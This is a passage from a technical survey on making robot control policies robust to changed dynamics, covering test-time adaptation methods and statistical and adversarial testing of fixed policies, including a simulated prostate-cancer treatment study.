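| Cassie | 1.4 times the friction | 2,800 | 142 | 151 |
| H1 (humanoid) | 15% more mass | 298 | 116 | 334 |
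| H1 | 1.3 times the friction | 465 | 373 | 2,043 |

Averaged over all conditions tested, the residual reduced the frozen policy's recovery time by 87% on Go1, 48% on Cassie, 30% on H1 and 20% on Scout, a wheeled robot. Jayasinghe and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a physical Scout. On Cassie, a domain-randomized policy recovered about as quickly without any correction.

Weak motors were much harder to correct for than added mass or friction, probably because no command can restore torque that a motor cannot produce. On Go1, the reward settled at about 67% of its normal level with the residual and 43% without it. An RMA policy, which had trained on such changes, earned a total reward of 15,208 in this test, compared with 13,520 for the frozen policy with the residual.

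Recovery time can also mislead, because a policy that loses little performance can score worse than one that loses a lot but recovers quickly. When Go1 became heavier, the RMA policy lost only about 3% of its normal performance but never regained half of that loss, so its recovery time was 4,500. Its total reward was still higher than the residual method's, at 21,923 compared with 20,150.

On the heavier Go1, recovery took 168 steps with the full method, 1,127 without the running averages that isolate sudden changes, and 3,367 when the gate no longer weakened corrections that opposed the policy. However, if a change makes the policy push too hard, the gate weakens the correction needed to make it push less, because that correction opposes the policy.

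### Using the motors' own sensors

L1 control and the residual method detect a change only after it has affected the robot's movement. Many servo motors also report their temperature, current and supply voltage, which can indicate weakness sooner. Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, use these readings to correct frozen robot-arm policies, many of which learned by imitating demonstrations. Their method, TeAR, passes the readings, the robot's state and the policy's action through a small transformer, which adjusts each component $a_j$ of the action:

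$$\tilde a_j=\mathrm{clip}(m_j a_j+b_j,\,-1,\,1).$$

The multiplier $m_j$ stays between 0.25 and 1.75, and the added term $b_j$ stays between −0.3 and 0.3. When all the readings are normal, a gate sets $m_j$ to 1 and $b_j$ to 0, so the policy's action passes through unchanged.

Sagar and Senanayake train the transformer in simulation to undo an assumed loss of motor strength. If the readings imply that a motor is at half strength, the target for a command of 0.4 is 0.8. A command of 0.8 would need a target of 1.6, but commands are limited to 1, so the motor can deliver only 0.5.

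TeAR raised average success in all 18 combinations of policy and task, though not under every fault. For one policy that lifts a block, success rose from 40% to 65% with simulated heating but fell from 45% to 40% with low voltage. On a physical arm, success rose from 75% to 85% with a hot shoulder motor, and from 70% to 85% when the wrist was also hot. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gains on the physical arm amount to two and three extra successes.

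The readings help only if the engineer knows roughly how they relate to strength. Sagar and Senanayake tested simulated motors that weakened in ways different from those assumed in training. The average success rate was 25.6% without correction, 30.6% with a simple formula that divides each command by the assumed remaining strength, and 31.8% with TeAR. The uncertainty intervals for TeAR's gains over both alternatives include zero, so much of the benefit may come from the assumed strength curves and little from the transformer.

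### Planning against a pessimistic model

Compensating for a disturbance works only when the old movement is still possible and still right. A planner can search for a different movement. Herremans and colleagues start from a policy trained with MBPO, an algorithm that also learns a value function V and several learned models, called an ensemble. Their planner works as follows at each step:

1. It takes the frozen policy's proposed actions for the next N steps and generates variations on them.
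2. It simulates each sequence with the learned model. After every predicted state $\bar s$, it adds a small shift δ that lowers the value, and continues from $\bar s+\delta$.
3. It stops a simulation if any two models in the ensemble predict next states more than a distance h apart.
4. It scores the sequences, generates new variations around the better ones, and repeats the process, seven times in all.
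5. It carries out the first action of the resulting plan and starts again from the next observed state.

To find the shift, the planner follows the slope of the value function downhill:

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{Proj}_\rho\left(\delta-\alpha\frac{\nabla V(\bar s+\delta)}{\lVert\nabla V(\bar s+\delta)\rVert}\right).$$

Here α is the step size, and $\mathrm{Proj}_\rho$ shortens δ to length ρ if it is longer. One to three of these updates were enough. On the hopper, value presumably falls as the torso drops or tilts, so the shifts make each landing a little worse than the model predicts. The score of a complete sequence is then

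$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^N V(s_N).$$

The planner's uncertainty set therefore contains small movements of the predicted state. Unlike a KL set, it remains useful in a deterministic simulator.

Herremans and colleagues tested hoppers with altered torso mass and friction, and a two-jointed arm called Reacher with altered damping and gear ratio. They trained five policies per robot and ran each for 20 episodes in every condition. In every test, including those that changed two parameters at once, performance declined less with the planner than with the policy alone.

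Planning without the shifts often made the hopper no more robust, so the pessimism was responsible for the improvement there. On Reacher, planning alone already helped considerably, but performance fell below that of the original policy when the planner no longer stopped simulations where the models disagreed. An optimiser tends to find actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them, and the disagreement limit removes many of these.

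Looking further ahead helped the hopper up to about 70 steps, beyond which the model's errors outweighed the benefit. Herremans and colleagues chose 40 steps for the hopper and 5 for Reacher. On the hopper, the setting that controls the size of the shifts worked well between 0.045 and 0.075, but performance declined at 0.12. They tuned these settings by hand until robustness stopped improving, so an engineer who cannot test a robot under altered conditions may benefit less from the method.

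### Why the planner has no guarantee

A robust Markov decision process would require the value function of a policy that faces the worst dynamics at every future step. The planner has only the nominal V, which assumes that nothing will go wrong later. The two can disagree about which state is worse. Suppose two next states are within reach of the shift:

| Next state | Nominal value | Value if disturbances continue |
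|---|---|---|
| Fast but leaning forward | 90 | 20 |
| Slow but upright | 80 | 70 |

The planner shifts the prediction to the slow, upright state because that state has the lower nominal value. But the leaning state is more dangerous, since one more disturbance could make the hopper fall. The planner may therefore score the action much higher than its true worst-case value.

With N = 1, the calculation is a single robust Bellman update applied to the nominal value function. Longer simulations add more disturbances and make the score more pessimistic, but it is not guaranteed to approach the true worst case. Because the final term $V(s_N)$ is the nominal value, the calculation also leaves out any disturbances after N steps. Herremans and colleagues argue that using the nominal value function in place of the robust one is still reasonable for many control tasks, because a state from which the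 hopper cannot avoid falling is bad under both.

### Fast enough for an arm, too slow for a hopper

A simulator waits while the planner calculates, but a real robot keeps moving. The hopper's policy acts every 0.008 seconds. Farama Foundation's *Reacher* documentation gives 0.02 seconds for the arm. The table shows how long Herremans and colleagues' planner took per action on four graphics processors:

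| Processor | Hopper, 20 steps ahead | Reacher, 5 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 0.008 s | 0.02 s |
| RTX 4090 | 0.09 s | 0.015 s |
| H200 | 0.09 s | 0.014 s |
| A6000 | 0.15 s | 0.019 s |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 0.12 s | 0.024 s |

Three of the four processors could control Reacher in real time. Even the fastest was 11 times too slow for the hopper, so it would take about 90 seconds to calculate eight seconds of hopping. The hopper timings are for 20-step plans, but Herremans and colleagues list 40 steps in their settings, so the full version would probably be even slower.

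Other robots may need fewer decisions per second. For users who add their own robot models, Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends control intervals between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds. A planner that needs 0.09 seconds would only just fit this range. The policy would also have to be trained at that slower rate, since one trained to correct a hop every 0.008 seconds may fail with only 11 corrections per second.

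The planner's model also still describes the original robot, no matter how long the changed one runs. *Sandwich-Residuals* (2026) addresses this by adding small trainable corrections around a frozen learned model. In a maze task with 50 times the normal damping, the corrections raised success from 46.4% to 66.0%, while adapting the pretrained model directly reached 59.2%. Direct adaptation worked better than the corrections for several changes that affected only the scene's appearance.

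### Choosing among stored behaviours

An engineer can also make the robust choice once, before the robot starts. A behaviour foundation model provides many policies $\pi_z$, each indexed by a vector z and producing a different behaviour. It learns from a robot's exploratory movements, without a particular task. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) uses a type that learns two functions. F(s, a, z) summarises where the robot will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows $\pi_z$, and B(s′) summarises a state s′ it might reach. The product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$ indicates how often the robot will visit s′, with later visits counting for less.

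These functions make it easy to find a behaviour for a new task. If the task has a reward r(s), and φ is the distribution of states in the training data, then

$$z=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\phi}\big[B(s)\,r(s)\big],\qquad Q(s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

The engineer only has to calculate an average to get z, and $\pi_z$ then picks the action with the highest estimated return Q.

Agrawal and colleagues work from demonstrations, without a reward. The ordinary method chooses the z whose policy best matches the demonstrated actions, averaged over the states in the demonstrations. Changed dynamics would lead the robot to visit some of these states more often and others less. They therefore minimise the worst average over all nearby distributions of states:

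$$\min_z\;\max_{\rho:\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\rho,\rho_0)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[\ell_z(s)\big].$$

Here $\ell_z(s)$ is the mismatch between $\pi_z$ and the demonstrated action in state s, and $\rho_0$ is the distribution of states in the demonstrations. Under the constraint, the probability of any set of states can change by at most ε.

Suppose the demonstrations contain four equally common states. One vector gives mismatches of 0, 0, 1 and 3, and another gives 1.2 in every state. The ordinary method chooses the first vector because its average mismatch is lower, at 1.0 compared with 1.2. With ε = 0.25, the worst distribution moves a quarter of the probability from a state with no mismatch to the state with a mismatch of 3. This raises the first vector's average to 1.75 but leaves the second's at 1.2, so the robust method chooses the second.

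This calculation, called RBFM-Light, allows distributions that no real dynamics could produce. A second version, RBFM-Heavy, also requires that the robot be in a state no more often than it starts or arrives there. RBFM-Heavy is less pessimistic but harder to compute. The ordinary method took about 1 minute per task, RBFM-Light 5 minutes and RBFM-Heavy 10. Two older robust methods that learn each task separately took more than five hours. Once the engineer has chosen z, the robot runs $\pi_z$ with no extra computation per step.

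Agrawal and colleagues tested 12 tasks on three simulated robots, with changes such as heavier bodies, weaker motors and softer ground. A behaviour foundation model generated four demonstrations for each task. RBFM-Heavy generally did best under changed dynamics, followed by RBFM-Light and then the ordinary method, and the gaps widened as the changes got larger. But the underlying model needed plenty of data. In a test on a walking robot, the three methods' results differed consistently with 1 million recorded transitions but not with 100,000.

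The theory is little help in choosing ε. Its bound on how far the distribution of visited states can shift, like the simulation lemma, is uninformative at γ = 0.99 once next-state probabilities change by more than about 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues instead compared values from 0.2 to 1.0 on a four-legged robot jumping on softer ground. Small values gave higher returns on normal ground, but those returns fell sharply on soft ground, and they chose 0.8 for all their experiments.

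The method also has limits that no value of ε removes. The demonstrations show the right actions for the original robot, and the robust z is still chosen to reproduce them. If a heavier robot needs a different action in the same state, the demonstrations do not contain it. The calculation also gives no weight to states missing from the demonstrations, although a changed robot may well reach them. Finally, z stays fixed while the robot runs, so it is not updated if a motor weakens halfway through a task.

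## Updating a policy in deployment without a reward signal

If a motor weakens halfway through a task, a robot could respond by changing its policy's weights while it works. Ordinary reinforcement learning would need a reward for this, and a deployed robot seldom receives one. In a simulated pushing task, the reward can depend on the exact distance between a cube and its target, because the simulator stores both positions. A real robot may have only a camera image. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) point out in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* that engineers can write a detailed reward fairly easily for training, but that providing one in deployment is often impractical.

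Without a reward, another signal must determine how the weights change. Researchers have used the error on a prediction task, the policy's uncertainty about its own actions, the value function left over from training, and a report of success or failure after the episode. The first three are only indirectly related to the return, so an update can improve the measure it optimizes and still make the robot perform worse.

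### Predicting the robot's own actions

Hansen and colleagues' method, policy adaptation during deployment (PAD), divides the policy into an encoder, which turns camera images into features, and an action head, which turns features into an action. A second head shares the encoder. It receives the features of two consecutive observations and predicts the action that the robot took between them. The robot always knows the right answer, so it can calculate the error without any outside help:

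$$L=\big\lVert a_t-g\big(e(o_t),\,e(o_{t+1})\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here e is the encoder, g the prediction head and $o_t$ the observation at time t. During training, the network learns to increase reward and reduce L at the same time. In deployment, the robot takes one gradient step on L after each action, which changes the encoder and prediction head but not the action head. Predicting the next features instead would allow a trivial solution, because the encoder could make them perfectly predictable by outputting zero for every image.

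The researchers tested PAD in 36 environments, including control tasks with new colours or video backgrounds, a maze game with new textures, and a robot arm. It did better than the same network with frozen weights in 31 of them. It also beat domain randomization in six of nine tasks with new colours. The randomized policy had trained on 100 colour schemes from a narrower range than the test colours, because training on the full range did not converge. On a real arm pushing a cube over a patterned tablecloth, PAD succeeded in 88% of 25 runs, compared with 64% for both the frozen network and the randomized policy. These results were an early sign that a policy could improve in deployment without a reward, but they don't show how PAD would compare with the broader randomization that engineers use now.

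The prediction task has to suit the policy's task. In the maze game, PAD raised the return in all four environments when the second head predicted how far an image had been rotated. When the head predicted actions instead, the updates lowered the return in all four, in one case from 239 to −460.

### Changed appearance and changed physics

A patterned tablecloth changes the image, but a cube in a given position still needs much the same push. If the updates restore the features from training, the fixed action head works again. If the dynamics change, however, even those features may no longer lead to the right action.

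Suppose a cart's encoder outputs one feature, the cart's speed, and the prediction head infers each command from the change in that feature. If the motor falls to half strength, each command changes the speed half as much, so the prediction head guesses half the true command. Doubling the feature removes the error, but the action head then receives twice the real speed. Suppose its command is proportional to the gap between the feature and a target speed. If the target is zero, the cart brakes twice as hard, which exactly makes up for the weak motor. If the target is 1 metre per second, the cart settles at 0.5. On a frictionless track, the frozen policy would have reached the right speed, only more slowly. (PAD could also remove the error by changing the prediction head, which would leave the policy as it was.)

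Hansen and colleagues' own tests show that adaptation can nevertheless help when the dynamics change. The table gives success rates over 50 versions of a simulated pushing task:

| Change | Ordinary SAC policy | PAD network, frozen | PAD network, adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's mass, size and friction | 66% | 72% | 82% |
| Position of the arm's mount | 68% | 86% | 84% |
| Speed of the arm's tip | 70% | 70% | 78% |
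| All of these | 56% | 48% | 76% |

Only the last gain is too large to put down to chance.

Results were less encouraging in *Extending Test-Time Domain Adaptation to Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Oswald, 2025), a Duke University master's thesis that used similar auxiliary tasks to adapt SAC policies. The networks risked overfitting to the auxiliary task, which severely degraded control, especially when a policy had to adapt to several environments in sequence. Hansen and colleagues had seen no such severe degradation in episodes ten times the usual length, where adaptation raised the return in six of seven tasks and lowered it by about 1% in the other. However, those episodes changed only colours, so what the action head had learned remained valid throughout.

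Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, argue that PAD treats a change in physics as a change in perception. Their method, SCOUT, represents the physics separately, in a vector q that feeds both the policy and a model f of what each action will do. After each attempt, the robot adjusts q to reduce the model's error:

$$q\leftarrow q-\alpha\nabla_q\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert f(q,a_t,o_t)-E(o_{t+1})\big\rVert^2,$$

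where E compresses the observed outcome and α is the step size. All the network weights stay frozen. Training rehearses these updates on recorded attempts, many of them failures, and adjusts the networks so that the updated q leads to the right next action. PAD's training includes no such check that a better prediction leads to a better action.

In a test with simulated doors that look alike but open differently, SCOUT succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 61% for a similar policy without adaptation and 68% for one that received its past attempts as an extra input. SCOUT needed an average of 1.8 to 2.7 attempts to pick up a real bar with unevenly distributed weight, compared with 3.0 to 3.6 without adaptation. Like the policies that adapt through memory, SCOUT depends on the range of conditions covered in training. When a simulated bar's centre of mass lay in gaps within that range, the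 average rose from 2.3 attempts to 4.6, close to the 5.0 of a policy that did not adapt.

### Making the policy more certain

A policy that assigns probabilities to its actions also provides a measure of its own uncertainty, the entropy:

$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a).$$

*Tent* (2020) adapts classifiers to new, unlabeled data by lowering the entropy of their predictions. Entropy is highest when all options are equally likely and zero when one is certain. *Test-time Adapted Reinforcement Learning with Action Entropy Regularization* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to policies trained from fixed datasets, to steer them away from actions that the data did not cover. For robots, whose actions are continuous, the method narrows the distribution from which the policy draws actions.

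To limit the damage from bad updates, the method uses a KL constraint to keep the policy close to the original and changes only the layer-normalization parameters, a small set of numbers that rescale signals inside the network. On a hopper dataset, the method's return was 13.6% higher than that of CQL, a cautious algorithm for learning from fixed data.

But nothing in the entropy depends on whether an action is correct. With two actions, let p be the probability of the first and $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A step that lowers the entropy moves z in the direction

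$$-\frac{dH}{dz}=p(1-p)\,z,$$

which always points away from zero. The likelier action therefore becomes likelier still. Suppose a policy chooses left with probability 0.6, and the updates raise this to 0.9. If left is correct, its success rate rises from 60% to 90%. If a change in the environment has made right the correct choice, its success rate falls from 40% to 10%. A KL limit of about 0.02 would stop the updates at 0.7, which reduces the harm but also the benefit.

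*ETTRL* (2025) describes a similar problem in language models that train on labels derived from their own answers. Early labels are often wrong, and the model can become confident in them before it has explored alternatives.

### Using the value function from training

Engineers often discard the value function once training ends. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, keep it as a substitute for reward, after finding Tent ineffective on walking robots. Their method, TEMPO, uses a frozen network that predicts a distribution Z over returns for each observation and action. The mean of this distribution is Q. Every 128 steps, TEMPO changes the policy's weights slightly to increase

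$$\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[Q\big(o_i,\pi(o_i)\big)+\lambda H\big(Z(o_i,\pi(o_i))\big)\Big]$$

over B stored observations. TEMPO raises entropy where Xu and colleagues lower it, but this is the entropy of the predicted returns, not of the actions. The term discourages the policy from exploiting predictions that are confident but wrong. TEMPO also favours stored observations with a low Q, because those are where the robot is probably in trouble.

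The frozen value function contains no information about the new dynamics. If the policy already chose the action with the highest Q in every state, the updates without the entropy term would change nothing, however heavy the robot became. The gains probably come from unusual postures, where the policy had too little practice in training to learn the action with the highest Q. Unlike the value function of Peng and colleagues, this one must also work from the robot's own sensors.

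Alfarra and colleagues fixed 3 kg and 2 kg weights to the left legs of a real Unitree Go2 robot and let it adapt for four minutes. Its average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150, and it improved on all five commands. In simulations that combined a payload with slippery or rocky ground, the average return was 11.2 without adaptation, 12.5 when the updates only maximised Q, and 14.1 with TEMPO. Most of these policies had trained on flat ground without randomization, so broader training might have achieved some of the same gains. But TEMPO also improved an RMA policy, which already adapts using its recent history.

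### Learning from success or failure

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that one such model, OpenVLA, can miss a bowl and still carry on towards the plate where the bowl belongs. It made similar movements even when the researchers hid the bowl from its camera image. They conclude that the model partly replays memorised movements. Their method tries to interrupt this in four steps:

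1. It measures the entropy of the model's action probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by three. The result sets how many altered copies of the camera image to make.
2. The frozen model processes the original image and the copies. A small additional network, the perturbation head, adjusts the score of each possible action.
3. The images vote on each component of the action separately, such as a movement along one axis. Votes on complete actions rarely produced agreement.
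4. After the episode, the perturbation head learns from the outcome. Actions from successful episodes become more likely, and actions from failed ones less likely. After a success, a KL term also steadies the update.

Unlike entropy minimization, this method can correct a confident mistake. If the model chooses a wrong action with probability 0.9 and the episode fails, the update lowers that probability. It also lowers the probability of any correct actions in the same episode, so the method needs several episodes to separate the wrong actions from the correct ones.

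On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, Zang and colleagues report an average success rate of 77%, compared with 69% for their own run of OpenVLA and 75% in OpenVLA's published results. A separate breakdown shows what each part contributes:

| Task group | OpenVLA | Voting only | Feedback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85% | 80% | 86% | 89% |
| Object | 62% | 50% | 67% | 72% |
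| Goal | 81% | 77% | 81% | 85% |
| Long | 56% | 56% | 57% | 59% |

Voting without feedback made the robot worse in three groups and no better in the fourth. Performance also generally fell as the maximum number of copies rose from zero to four. This is hard to reconcile with the last column, where voting adds to the benefit of feedback. On 57 Atari games, the method raised another model's average score from 0.97 to 1.07, where 1 is human level, and improved its score on 47 of them.

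The method still relies on a reward, because someone or something must report after each episode whether it succeeded. It also retrains a small part of the controller, with 9 million adjustable weights. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, object that feedback after the episode comes too late to rescue the task in progress. They use a pretrained model to estimate from the camera images how much of the task is complete, and treat each increase as a reward. When an object moved during the task, this raised OpenVLA's success rate from 36% to 43%. However, each update is based only on immediate progress, so it may discourage an arm from backing away to get a better grip.

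### Searching a repertoire after damage

A different approach is possible when a robot can measure its own performance. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a depth camera to estimate its walking speed. Before deployment, they ran millions of simulated trials to build a map of about 13,000 gaits. The map sorts gaits by how long each leg touches the ground and stores the fastest gait found for each combination of contact times.

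When the robot's performance drops, it picks a promising gait from the map, tries it and measures its speed. A statistical model then updates the predicted speeds of that gait and similar ones, so one failure can rule out many gaits that rely on a broken leg. The search stops when a tested gait exceeds 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait. For example, if the best prediction is 0.25 metres per second, a measured speed of 0.23 is enough.

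The researchers shortened, disabled or removed legs. The robot typically recovered in about a minute, after eight trials. Its new gaits reached median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for a standard hand-designed gait with the same damage. The robot did not need to diagnose the fault, but it had to measure its speed to search for a new gait. The repertoire also has to contain a gait that works, and the robot must be able to survive the failed trials.

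### Drift, forgetting and an untested policy

Updates that continue for hours can accumulate errors, and a policy that adapts to ice may lose the ability to walk on carpet. PAD limits both risks by starting each episode from the trained weights, but it has to relearn every time. Alfarra and colleagues instead let the changes accumulate as conditions became harder, then returned the simulated robot to flat ground, where it immediately performed as well as it had with the original policy. This tested only one familiar environment.

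Freezing most of the network protects what it has learned but does not by itself limit what the robot does. For example, Zang and colleagues' perturbation head can override the frozen model's choice, whereas Jayasinghe and colleagues' residual correction can change an action only up to a fixed amount. If the robot checks a KL constraint only in the states it has visited, its actions in other states can still change by more than the constraint allows, because the same weights determine them.

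Any test before deployment applies only to the original weights. The Go2 takes 50 control steps per second, so four minutes of adaptation can include about 94 updates, and two identical robots on different ground will end up with different policies. An engineer can store the original weights and restore them if the robot gets worse, but without a reward or a measurement like walking speed, there may be no reliable way to detect the decline.

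## Testing a fixed policy in perturbed environments

If a policy's weights will stay fixed in deployment, an engineer can test the same policy beforehand. The basic test is to run the policy in several altered environments and record its return in each. The choice of environments and the number of runs in each affect what the engineer can learn from the results.

### Sweeping the parameters

A parameter sweep has five steps:

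1. Freeze the weights and switch off any random exploration left over from training.
2. Vary one parameter at a time and hold the others at their nominal values. Continue past the ends of the training range until the policy fails.
3. Vary several parameters together.
4. Run several episodes at each setting, from different starting states.
5. Report the return at every setting, along with the average and the lowest.

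The full curve matters because policies with the same average can fail in different ways. One may lose a little return at every load, while another works perfectly up to 20% extra mass and falls over beyond that. An engineer who can keep the extra mass below 20% would choose the second.

Zouitine and colleagues tested policies on an evenly spaced grid of environment parameters, varying several at once. On the hopper, they varied ground friction, torso mass and thigh mass, and trained each method ten times. The table includes M2TD3, which trains against an adversary that sets the environment parameters directly.

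| Method | Average return | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 1,688 | 245 |
| M2TD3 | 1,193 | 274 |
| Conventional training | 733 | 69 |
| RARL | 276 | 170 |

RARL's lowest return was more than twice that of conventional training, but its average return was less than half as high. Every method's lowest return was poor. A hopper earns about 1,000 just for standing still through a full episode, so even M2TD3's policies usually fell early in their worst setting.

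The grid also includes only hoppers lighter than the original. Torso mass runs from 0.1 to 3.0, while the nominal torso has a mass of 3.53, so the results do not show how the policy would perform on a heavier hopper.

The lowest average return in a sweep tends to underestimate the policy's true return in that setting, because it partly reflects bad luck. Suppose a policy's true average return is 1,000 in each of 1,000 settings, with a standard deviation of 200 between episodes. If the engineer averages five episodes per setting, the lowest of the 1,000 averages will be about 710 by chance alone. Rerunning the worst few settings with new episodes corrects this.

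### What simple tests miss

Single-parameter sweeps miss failures that occur only when two parameters change together. Suppose a robot can stand as long as the ratio of its motor strength to its mass is at least 0.6 of the nominal ratio. With 40% more mass, the robot is at 0.71, and with motors at 70% strength, it is at 0.70, so it passes both sweeps. With both changes, it is at 0.50 and falls. In RobustRLlib's tests, a combination of changes cut the scores of two of the strongest hopper policies by more than half.

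Testing every combination of parameter values soon becomes impossible, but testing every pair of parameters is often practical. With eight parameters and five values for each, the full grid has 390,625 settings. Pairwise testing needs 700, because there are 28 pairs with 25 combinations each. It can still miss a failure that occurs only when three parameters change together.

Testing on random draws from the training distribution covers combined changes but overstates a policy's robustness, because no test setting lies outside the training ranges and harmful combinations within them can be rare. If a policy fails only when mass and friction are both in the worst tenth of their ranges, just 1% of independent uniform draws will trigger the failure. OpenAI's block-turning policy trained with manually set ranges, for example, did well in simulated tests drawn from those ranges but poorly on the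 real robot hand.

Such tests also make comparisons unfair, because a policy trained on wider ranges faces a harder test. Hamed and colleagues avoided this by drawing their test environments once and using the same ones for every algorithm and training range.

### How many runs are enough

If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.049. Seeing no failures in 300 runs therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For large n, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

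| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The GRAM controller succeeded in all 15 difficult trials on a real robot, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% in such trials.

The runs must be independent. Suppose an engineer tests a robot 30 times on each of ten floors and sees no failures. If the floor alone decides whether the robot falls, the engineer has only ten independent results, and the upper limit on the chance of failure on a new floor is 26%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent runs would give.

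The limit also applies only to the distribution the engineer drew the tests from. Suppose a robot always falls on wet floors, and 1% of test floors are wet. The robot has a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. If 20% of the floors in deployment are wet, it will fall in a fifth of its runs.

Comparing two policies can take more runs than testing one. An engineer needs about 900 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 85%.

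### Searching for rare failures

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are rare but very severe. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a company that considers one at-fault crash worse than losing 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would need to test-drive its car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is safe enough, and about 300 million miles to be 95% confident.

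The same problem arose with a simulated humanoid trained to stand. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the formula above, a random test would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding a fall, which is more episodes than the humanoid was trained on.

One method trains a neural network to predict from the starting conditions how likely a policy is to fail. The finished policy fails too rarely to provide enough training examples, so the network learns from records of earlier versions of the policy, which failed more often. To search for a failure, the method draws many starting conditions from their usual distribution, runs the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats.

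The predictor found a fall after a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. Replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training took a median of 10,000 episodes. In a driving simulator, where the starting condition was the shape of the track, the predictor found a crash in 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

A search like this exaggerates how often the policy fails, because it concentrates on dangerous cases. To estimate the true rate, Uesato and colleagues keep each randomly drawn starting condition x with a probability a(x) that rises with its predicted risk, then correct for the selection:

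$$\hat p=\frac{\bar a}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C_t}{a(x_t)}.$$

Here T is the number of episodes run, $C_t$ is 1 if episode t fails and 0 otherwise, and $\bar a$ is the average of a(x) over the normal distribution of starting conditions.

Suppose 1% of starting conditions are hard and lead to failure 1% of the time, while the rest never lead to failure. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the method keeps every hard condition and 1% of the easy ones, about half of its episodes start from hard conditions, so about 1 in 200 episodes fails. Weighting each failure by $\bar a$ = 0.0199 brings the estimate back to 1 in 10,000.

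A poor predictor makes the estimate less efficient but does not bias it, as long as a(x) is above zero wherever the policy can fail. The method helps little if the finished policy fails in ways that earlier versions did not. The experiments varied only the starting conditions, not the dynamics.

### Training an adversary against a frozen policy

An optimiser can search for dynamics that lower a policy's return. CMA-ES, for example, tries a batch of parameter settings, moves towards those with the lowest returns, and repeats. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) uses CMA-ES to find the policy's worst environment and checks the result against a grid search, which is reliable for a few parameters but does not scale to many. The engineer must limit the number of trials, and must also limit the size of the changes so that the task stays possible.

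An adversary can also change the dynamics while the policy runs. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, used such an adversary to test policies for treating simulated patients with prostate cancer. Each month, the policy decides whether the patient takes abiraterone, which suppresses one type of cancer cell but not a resistant type. The two types compete, so continuous treatment removes the cells that hold the resistant ones back. The policy observes only PSA, a blood marker of tumour size, and its return is the number of months until the tumour is 20% larger than at the start, capped at 65.

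The researchers froze each policy and trained a new adversary to shorten the patients' progression-free time. Each month, the adversary selected one of 32 versions of the disease, which differed in how fast the cells grew and how strongly they competed. The simulator used that selection in a set share of months and a random version in the rest. They ran the test on the 32 versions used to train the robust policy and on another 32 drawn from the same distribution.

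The table gives the average number of progression-free months. AT50, a rule from a clinical trial, pauses the drug when PSA has halved and resumes it when PSA returns to its original level. The robust policy was trained against an adversary that controlled half the months.

| Disease versions | Months controlled by adversary | Ordinary policy | Robust policy | AT50 | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
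| Original only | None | 50.4 | 48.5 | 29.6 | 15.8 |
| Training | None | 45.7 | 53.1 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| Training | Half | 31.0 | 39.7 | 15.5 | 14.6 |
| Training | All | 17.5 | 25.1 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Held out | None | 47.3 | 53.7 | 20.2 | 16.8 |
| Held out | Half | 29.6 | 37.9 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Held out | All | 17.4 | 20.1 | 12.1 | 13.3 |

When the adversary controlled every month, the robust policy beat the ordinary one by 7.6 months on the training versions but by only 2.7 on the held-out ones. The ordinary policy did equally well on both sets, so the lead did not shrink simply because the held-out versions were harder. Testing only on the training versions would have made the benefit look almost three times as large.

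The averages also don't show the harm to some patients. When the disease varied at random among the training versions, the ordinary policy's average fell by only 9%, but the share of patients whose cancer progressed more than three months earlier than under continuous treatment rose from 0.2% to 8.9%.

Errors in the PSA readings affected the policies differently from changes in the disease. With random errors of up to about 20%, the ordinary policy's average fell from 50.4 months to 33.0, and the robust policy's fell from 48.5 to about 37. A policy trained with such errors averaged 44.5 months when tested with them.

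The results also depend on the definition of progression. If tumour growth counts as progression only while the patient is taking the drug, the learned policy's advantage over AT50 in the original model shrinks from 21 months to about one. Under that definition, a rule that withholds the drug whenever the simulation allows it does as well as the learned policy.

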